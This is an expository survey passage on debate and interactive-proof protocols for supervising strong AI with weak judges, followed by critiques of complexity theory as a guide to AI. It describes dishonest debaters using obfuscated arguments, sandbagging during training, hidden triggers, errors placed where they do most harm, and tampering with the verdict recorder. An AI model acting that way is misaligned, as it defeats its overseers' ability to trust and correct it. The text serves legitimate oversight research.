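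A prover who claimed that the total was 4 would need a different formula, such as 2x + 1. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there. The true value is 6, but the false formula gives 11, so the prover has to defend another false claim with one fewer variable. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, the false formula is very unlikely to give the true value. When no variables remain, the verifier can calculate the answer directly. Shamir extended this method from counting to formulas in which "for some" and "for every" alternate.

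The method fails when the answer depends on human judgement, because you can ask a person whether a clause in a contract is fair but not what they would think if "true" were replaced by 5. Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, and for some oracles IP is smaller than PSPACE. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote a rule from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it still holds when everyone can consult an oracle. Adding a second prover who argues for the opposite answer makes such results possible.

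### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, the judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge does not have to hear everything relevant to either destination.

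The theoretical version replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. For example, Alice might argue that the following statement is true, and Bob that it is false: for some x, for every y, there is some z such that "x or y" is true and z differs from y. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and the judge checks the result. Alice can win by making x true and then choosing z to be the opposite of Bob's y. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her choice and win, and the corresponding statement would be false. With either order of moves, the debater who is right can force a win.

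The judge checks only one combination of values. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, but the debate takes only 100 moves. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated in polynomial time into formulas of this kind, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem by watching two optimal debaters. The judge never needs arithmetic on values other than true and false, so the result also holds with any oracle.

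Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are below some large number. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice divides that half in the same way, and after at most 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to work it out.

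### From algorithms to people

In the proposal, the judge stands for a person, and "polynomial" stands for the amount of work a person could manage. The match is loose, because a polynomial limit grows with the size of the question and a person's attention does not. "Optimal play" stands for the behaviour training is supposed to approach. *AI safety via debate* describes the complexity results as "analogies only", with no expectation that practical machine learning will solve every problem in PSPACE. The paper concludes from the theorem that a weak judge need not limit what AI systems can learn to do safely, if good enough debaters are available.

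They based the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and said that only experiments could settle whether this is true. A human judge might, for example, cling to a prior belief or fail to follow the argument. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes explicit that the theorem lets the judge trust the answer only if the judge knows that the debaters are playing optimally. The judge may have no way to verify this. With weaker debaters, a wrong answer may win because the other debater missed the right reply.

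Language models in 2018 were not good enough to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing real pixels from the image. The table shows how often the judge was right.

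| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar commits to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the first, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, but the experimenters counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not show that a stroke of the 8 was missing.

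The debaters chose their moves by search, with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. They could see the whole image, so they knew more than the judge, whereas the theorem is about debaters who can compute more. The experiment showed that competing debaters can choose informative evidence for a weak judge, but it did not test whether an honest debater can find the flaw in a complicated argument.

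### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. In theory, this cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

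They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose two debaters are asked whether a 2,048-bit product of two large primes has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

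Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and would be true about half the time if the main answer were wrong. The answer becomes easier to defend once the debater assumes the subclaim. After many such steps, the debater has probably assumed enough falsehoods to support the answer, but neither side knows which assumptions are false.

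A judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Random checks help only if there are many mistakes or few steps. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake.

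The 2018 theorem limited the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. Giving one party unlimited power removed the difficulty that mattered, as it does in public-key cryptography. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters must also run in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time program that uses random numbers can check a written proof. A single AI system could submit that proof, although a debate might still save the judge from reading all of it.

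### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, required that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

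They proved that this works for any computation of T steps. The honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. For example, if a model drafted a very long contract, people would have to examine only a small, fixed number of sentences to decide whether to reward the model. The protocol prevents obfuscation because each step follows from earlier ones that Alice has already written down, so Bob can find a mistake by checking the steps in order.

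The first result assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. A second protocol allows people to disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of people would call its method flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the share who consider the method flawed is close enough to 75%.

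Many small errors in such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if every human judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. The constants are also large, and with K = 1 the published protocol requires about 20 million human ratings to settle one dispute. Proofs often use larger constants than necessary, but this number may still be far too large to use, even though it does not grow with the task.

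The main limitation is that Alice has to write an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be infeasible even for a powerful AI system. The system might reach its answer through a short computation that uses its own concepts, while an explanation in human terms would be much longer. If the system needs n steps and the human version needs n³, a computation of 10,000 steps requires an explanation of a trillion steps.

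### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a debate meant to examine only part of such an explanation. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. Human judgement settles the last subclaim.

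Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals, one of which contains the smaller factor. Bob doesn't know which one, so he assigns a 90% probability to each interval containing no factor. If Alice can't find the factor either, she will probably choose an interval without one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she then splits that interval into ten, his new estimates will typically be off by only one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she identifies, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

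However, Bob can also cast doubt on a true claim by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Alice can win when she is right only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

For example, suppose a conclusion depends on what the majority of 99 studies found. If 66 support it, 17 of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. An argument in which every step has to be right is also fragile, since its ρ equals the number of steps.

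The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, where d is the number of levels of subclaims.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

Alice therefore has to answer nearly all questions correctly to maximise her reward. Bob's strategy may consult Alice's and needs only limited extra computation, but the limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Training would also have to detect tiny differences in reward, because with ρ = 4 and ten levels, the guaranteed reward is about one four-millionth of the largest reward possible in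 the last round.

The first preprint had an error in this theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers found the error, corrected the definition, and joined the revised paper as co-authors.

Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it, because some false claims backed by obfuscated arguments would look the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust conclusions that depend on many uncertain judgements all being right. Barnes and Christiano had been less optimistic, believing that many important decisions could not be justified by any argument small or robust enough to check this way.

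### How far stability can take debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

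If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her when fewer than half do, at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If the argument has five such levels, he reaches a false statement that a person can judge about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. This is a low success rate, but a person checking every statement at the bottom of the argument would have to check 99⁵, or about 10 billion.

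The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator in the 2025 protocol may need a different strategy for each prover. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as an oracle, so further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

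Chen and colleagues question whether a second debater is necessary. They doubt that developers can count on two AI systems having equal abilities and one of them being truthful. Their protocols use a single prover, and work if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. In the most efficient version, the verifier checks a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. They cite a proof that no single-prover method works for all computations, because some answers depend on every judgement being right.

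Stability therefore matters with or without a second debater. If one wrong judgement can change the answer, someone has to check every judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort differently. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge has to read to reach the right verdict, and concludes that a few human judgements can be enough even for complex tasks.

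### Experiments with language models

Later experiments used language models as debaters and judges. Li and colleagues consider 2024 work by teams led by Zachary Kenton and Akbir Khan some evidence that debate helps certain limited models judge other models' answers more accurately. In Khan's experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, so their advantage came more from information than from computing power, as in the experiment with digits.

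Developers have also used a similar method to train models for mathematics at large scale. According to Li and colleagues, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The second critic discourages the first from inventing mistakes. But the protocol is not exactly debate, and mathematics is unusual in that a patient reader can check every step.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to act as provers and verifiers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies how a limited but trusted verifier can learn to question a stronger prover that may try to mislead it. One of its tasks is to decide whether code meets its specification. The paper acknowledges a gap between these methods and the theory that inspired them. Chen and colleagues describe "self-proving" models, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. These models are closer to the theory,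 because the verifier follows an actual interactive proof and can reject a wrong answer regardless of how the model was trained. But this is possible only for problems that already have such a proof, which excludes most questions of human judgement.

Experiments can test whether the theorems' assumptions hold for people and trained models, though they cannot refute the theorems. For example, they could measure how often real arguments are stable or test whether training leads debaters to honest strategies. An improvement in a judge's accuracy supports the general idea that competition between models can help a weaker judge, but it does not answer either question. Barnes and Christiano's debates between people bear more directly on the theory, because they exposed the false assumption that the honest debater can always find the flaw.

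### The Alignment Project

UK AISI has made complexity theory part of its alignment research programme. Its Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million at launch, has support from governments, companies and philanthropists and offers grants of up to £1 million. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out one of the research areas the institute wants to fund. It describes debate as one of the most promising ways to supervise highly capable systems, but describes every existing protocol as inadequate in some way.

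Several of its open problems come from prover-estimator debate. The proof that Bob has a good strategy relies on an exponential-time algorithm to find it, and UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, an efficient program may exist without an efficient way to find it. Training might still find one, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

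Another problem is determining whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose each of 66 studies has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is less than one in ten million. If all the studies rely on the same data, which have a 5% chance of being faulty, that chance rises to 5%. An AI system could therefore make a weak argument look strong by citing many studies that share a hidden flaw. Human judges also share biases, so adding more judges may not correct a mistake.

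The agenda also covers how to stop a debater from withholding its best answers during training to keep training from reinforcing them. Other topics include hidden triggers that make a model misbehave and the heuristic arguments studied by the Alignment Research Center.

Even a protocol that works on nearly every question may not be safe enough. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, whereas a capable AI system might choose where they occur. A system that answers a million questions with a 0.1% error rate makes 1,000 errors. Random errors might do little harm, but a system with harmful aims could save them for the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage. UK AISI therefore expects theorems about debate to be only one part of the case that a system is safe.

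### Checking an agent without a theory of it

MIRI studied what counts as good reasoning and decision-making for an ideal agent. In debate, the question is which of a strong system's answers a weak judge can verify. The judge does not need a theory of how the system reasons or a formal definition of what people value, because debate treats human judgement as an oracle.

This starting point makes limits on computation part of the question. Each protocol specifies how much the judge has to read, how many human judgements it uses, and how much computing power an honest debater needs. When Barnes and Christiano found that honest debaters could not always locate a flaw, other researchers could add a limit on the debaters' computing time to the definition and look for protocols that met it. Adding a similar limit to MIRI's tiling agents would have meant replacing their central condition for trusting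 a successor, which is that a proof exists.

But debate does not address some of what MIRI wanted to explain. If people are confused about what "diamond" should mean in a new theory of physics, an oracle that returns their answers will repeat their confusion. The protocols also evaluate an answer by its supporting argument, and do not determine an AI system's goals or what it will do when nobody starts a debate.

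They are also better suited to step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge learned from data. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from having learned facts that people have not. Barnes and Christiano likewise distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. A model that has seen millions of medical scans might recognise a disease reliably without having any argument that a doctor could check step by step.

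## Doubts about complexity theory as the guide, 2006 to 2026

Complexity theorists can state how much a debate judge and an honest debater each have to compute, and prove that a debate protocol works within those limits. Complexity theory is harder to use for predicting what AI systems will be able to do. Most hardness results depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. They also usually concern the worst inputs as input size grows without limit, while a real system receives particular inputs of limited size. Some researchers therefore doubt that agent foundations would have done much better by replacing computability theory with complexity theory.

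### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue that AI systems will not rapidly improve themselves. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

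*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that such an AI could do better by copying itself or using more computers, whereas Naam's argument holds computing power fixed. Gwern's broader objection is that real tasks rarely require solving the worst case exactly. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, programs had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest.

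Even a small advantage at a hard task can matter a lot. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Both players face the same exponentially growing tree of moves, so the complexity of chess does not help predict this result.

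Some readers thought Gwern's case went too far. One replied that complexity classes are still useful evidence, since sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. This reader recommended looking at the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Another suggested that problems in harder classes tend to have larger constant factors because they are more complicated to describe.

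Worst cases also matter more when someone chooses the inputs. Gwern's own example is Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than merge sort. Merge sort never needs more than about 20 million comparisons to sort a million items, but Quicksort can need about 500 billion on a worst-case list. An attacker who can construct such lists can use them to overload a server. A judge in an AI debate faces a similar risk, since a dishonest debater may look for the rare argument that defeats the protocol. Gwern's objection is therefore stronger against predictions that AI will be weak than against using complexity theory to design safeguards.

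But attackers can also bypass a safeguard. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted information, such as intercepting computers in the mail to install hidden hardware. These methods work no matter how hard it is to factor large numbers. Similarly, a theorem about debate offers no protection if an AI system can tamper with the computer that records the judge's verdict.

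### A claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible

Iris van Rooij, who had applied complexity theory to human thought, later used it to argue that human-like AI is infeasible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, described in n bits, with something a person might do in it. She may use any present or future machine learning method to find a program of limited length that behaves somewhat like a person.

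The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and 10 of them would be human-like in each situation. A random guess is then right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by a margin such as 1/n², so for n = 100 it has to be right 1.01% of the time. Her method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast as n grows.

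The proof compares Dr. Ingenia's task with a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable under standard assumptions. In Hirahara's problem, the input is a set of random examples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, she would know that the first case held, and if not, the second. She could then solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so under the same assumptions no fast learning method can exist.

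Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would at best be a "decoy". It might look human-like in casual tests, but it would be wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Dr. Ingenia's method only needs to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it also works on Hirahara's examples, which can come from any source a fast program can sample. Human behaviour is highly structured. People playing chess, for example, mostly make legal moves. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on Hirahara's examples, so the proof establishes only that no fast method learns from every source. Researchers had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn.

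Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the argument with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would even show that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

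One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can do calculations, such as encrypting a message, that are infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easy if the examples include their written steps. If the examples leave out the steps and the secret key, learning may be impossible, but human-like AI doesn't require predicting encrypted messages without the key.

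Guerzhoy's rebuttal does not show, or claim to show, that human behaviour is feasible to learn. A proof either way would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also need to account for the built-in biases of particular learning methods, since a network designed for images can learn quickly from photographs even if no method works on arbitrary data. Concluding that human behaviour is intractable to learn because arbitrary data is intractable resembles calling ordinary chess intractable because chess on larger boards is EXPTIME-complete.

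In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) examined other claims about the limits of language models with the same care. Some are about computability, such as Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, and some are about complexity, but surprisingly many are about whether a model can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could probably represent one, so the question is whether training on text would produce it. If Guerzhoy is right, the most relevant theory for these disputes is learning theory, which is also where Kosoy started.

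Guerzhoy also questions the assumption that P ≠ NP in such arguments. A physical process on Earth produced people who use language. If that outcome is computationally infeasible assuming P ≠ NP, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy thinks doubting the assumption would be more reasonable. This is a reply to sweeping claims that no feasible process could produce human-level language. It is less relevant to Dr. Ingenia's problem, because evolution did not learn from recorded examples of human behaviour.

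### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a problem of agreement. Human or artificial agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their judgments on a set of tasks are close. The paper proves that they can always reach agreement, but that doing so may require exponential resources.

For agents with limited computing power, the amount of communication can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of each task's space of possible situations. If yes-or-no facts describe a situation, 30 facts give about a billion possible situations, and each further fact doubles the number. The number of messages then grows exponentially with the number of facts, even under the paper's method for agents with unlimited computing power. A separate lower bound shows that every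 method needs an exponential amount of communication if the agents have to agree on exponentially many distinct tasks.

Unlike most hardness results, this lower bound does not depend on P ≠ NP, because it counts communication. But like van Rooij's theorem, it leaves open which family of tasks is the right one. People who share a few principles may agree about many cases they have never discussed. The bound is a good reason to look for such principles instead of settling cases one at a time, but it does not show how many separate agreements safe AI would require.

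### Two theories that lost their grip

Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on the theory of AIXI, asks in *Paradigms for computation* why correct theorems have so often misled people about AI. His first example is recursion theory, also called computability theory. Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms that a program can generate can prove every truth of arithmetic. Some mathematicians concluded that no machine could take over their job of proposing new axioms. Wyeth thinks computers' growing skill at mathematics has made this conclusion look clearly mistaken.

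In Wyeth's view, logicians pictured a computer as a fixed set of instructions running in isolation. But people choose axioms partly from experience, and computers too can take in far more data than their original programs contain. He first suspected that logicians had underestimated input, but rejected this explanation because Turing's universal machine already accepts whole programs as input. He now thinks a large part of the explanation is that they did not study learning, or algorithms that sometimes fail. Misleading data can fool any learner, so learning does not meet the classical requirement that an algorithm always be right.

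Computational learning theory corrected this omission. Its theorems, beginning with Leslie Valiant's in 1984, guarantee that a learning algorithm will probably do well given enough data and time. By Wyeth's account, it was the leading theory of AI from about 2000 to 2020. But it doesn't convincingly explain why large neural networks perform well on new data. Language models add a difficulty because they learn at two levels. Training produces a network, which can then learn a new task from examples in its prompt. The theory mostly covers algorithms that people designed and can read, but training produces the algorithm for this second kind of learning.

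Wyeth compares a trained network to a large circuit. An ordinary program handles inputs of every length, but a circuit handles only one, and the best circuit for the next length may have nothing in common with it. This difference weakens both computability theory and complexity theory as guides for agent foundations. For any problem at any fixed input length, there is a circuit that gives the right answers, even if the problem is uncomputable, although the circuit may be enormous. For example, there are only 1,024 programs of exactly ten bits, so a circuit could store whether each one halts.

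To show that a network cannot do something, a theorist would therefore have to show that every circuit for the task is too large. Such proofs are notoriously difficult, and Wyeth describes the theory as practically nonexistent. He suspects that small circuits can do surprising things for reasons that mathematicians may not understand for centuries, or that have no short proof. He acknowledges that the comparison with circuits leaves out repetition, since a language model runs its network again for each new piece of text.

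Wyeth sees no reason why every successful rule of thumb should have an explanation. The Alignment Research Center bases its work on the opposite expectation, that outrageous coincidences happen for a reason. Wyeth is somewhat more hopeful about explaining how training produces networks that work well than about explaining the networks themselves. If he is right, researchers will understand the behaviour of advanced AI only indirectly, which he considers a bad sign for alignment.

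One reader of the essay thought the main error was simpler. Recursion theorists had asked whether a machine could do something at all, when they should have asked what a machine with severe limits could do. Without limits, nearly every problem becomes trivial, and human abilities are no longer hard to explain.

Wyeth replied that this was partly true, and that complexity theory is now much more active than recursion theory, but that it did not explain why the argument from Gödel's theorem had failed. The reader then pointed out that Gödel's theorem only prevents a machine from proving every mathematical truth, and does not prevent it from automating the mathematics people care about. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't involve limits on time or memory, so it supports Wyeth's point. Someone who insisted on polynomial time but still imagined a program that never learned from the world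 could have made much the same mistake.

Other readers criticized complexity theory itself. One noted that most of its central claims are still conjectures, and that the guarantees of computational learning theory are too weak to be meaningful for realistic networks. Another observed that theorists tend to develop whatever gives rich and satisfying mathematics. They have studied worst cases most thoroughly, although average cases usually matter more in practice.

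### No simple predictor is universally strong

Wyeth also draws on a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asked whether a simple program could predict nearly as well as Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor.

A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. As with speed priors, no predictor learns every computable sequence, because another program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. Legg's argument uses the length of this other program, which consists of only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions.

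If a predictor is 500 bits long and the extra instructions take 50, it fails on some sequence that a 550-bit program generates. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to 10,000 bits must therefore be nearly 10,000 bits long. Legg proved that predictors of about this length exist, so strong predictors are possible but have to be complicated.

Very general predictors are also hard to find by mathematics. A program could search through all proofs from some set of axioms until it found a proof that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, then print that predictor. The program would contain only the axioms, the search instructions and the number one million, which might take 1,020 bits. It would then be a 1,020-bit description of a predictor whose shortest description must be close to a million bits. This is a contradiction,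 so no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. Legg estimated that the limit for such proofs is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. He concluded that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

A limit on computing time does not remove the first result, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. A version of the theorem still holds if we measure a predictor's complexity by its length and running time together. The kind of self-reference Turing used therefore remains an obstacle in both computability theory and complexity theory.

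However, the sequences that no simple predictor can learn take extremely long to compute. If a program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, one short predictor can learn the sequence. After n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches the data. By the 100th bit, this takes about 10⁶⁰ steps. So if we limit the world's computing power but not the predictor's, eventual prediction becomes trivial. Legg suggested limiting both and asking how quickly the predictor learns, but expected the analysis to be much harder. Kosoy's agenda later required limits of this kind.

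Language models avoid the theorem in a different way. A simple training program can read a huge amount of text and become a complicated predictor before anyone tests it. Defeating this predictor by Legg's method would require a copy of the trained model, not just the training program. Wyeth concludes that a simple learning algorithm can become powerful, but he doubts that it will stay understandable as it learns.

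A reader objected that the laws of physics may have a short description, in which case a simple learner might be good enough for our world. Wyeth answered that an agent has only limited sensors at one place in the universe. To predict what it will observe, it needs to know where it is as well as the laws of physics, and the description of its location may be long.

### A return to unlimited computation

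Wyeth raised a further doubt in a message to Boaz Barak, co-author of a well-known complexity theory textbook. Agent foundations researchers want to understand how to reason about computations too long to carry out, including the reasoning of a more capable successor. Wyeth wondered whether this problem is as hard as much of complexity theory, perhaps even literally, in that it contains complete problems for well-known complexity classes. If so, researchers could hardly expect to solve it before someone builds human-level AI.

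Kosoy and Appel's estimators show why this is plausible. An estimate is optimal in their sense only if no fast program can do noticeably better. A theory that identified the optimal estimate for every question would have to determine whether such programs exist, which complexity theorists have been unable to do. But Kosoy and Appel defined an optimal estimator and proved results about it without determining this. Wyeth's doubt, which he posed as a question, applies more to a complete theory than to partial results.

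He told Barak that he was exploring a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power, which would avoid complexity theory. The members of MIRI's agent foundations team had already left in 2024 to continue as independent researchers, while MIRI concentrated on policy and public communication.

AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it predicts. An obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and observations as a single string. Wyeth and Hutter studied this idea in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their agent, Joint AIXI, uses this prior to predict each observation from the history and its next action, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

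Like Solomonoff's predictions, this probability is only limit computable, so Joint AIXI plans for an environment outside the class that defines its prior. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent can fail to learn some sequences that an adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter used Joint AIXI to turn informal complaints about AIXI into statements they could prove, and did not propose it as a good design.

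Wyeth and Hutter, with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, also wrote the 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth, which instead relies on a shared reflective oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach for groups of learning agents. Each agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma considers two histories equally likely, one in which it and its copy both cooperate and one in which both defect. If it assumes that it will cooperate, only the first history remains, and it expects a payoff of 3. If it assumes that it will defect, only the second remains, and it expects 1. It therefore cooperates. The joint approach gives one answer to Soares and Fallenstein's question about how an agent should reason about its copies, and the answer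 doesn't depend on how much computing power the agent has.

These theories treat the agent's actions as part of the world it predicts, but they do not account for the time its reasoning takes. Wyeth acknowledged to Barak that an unbounded theory may miss the problems of self-trust that matter for alignment.
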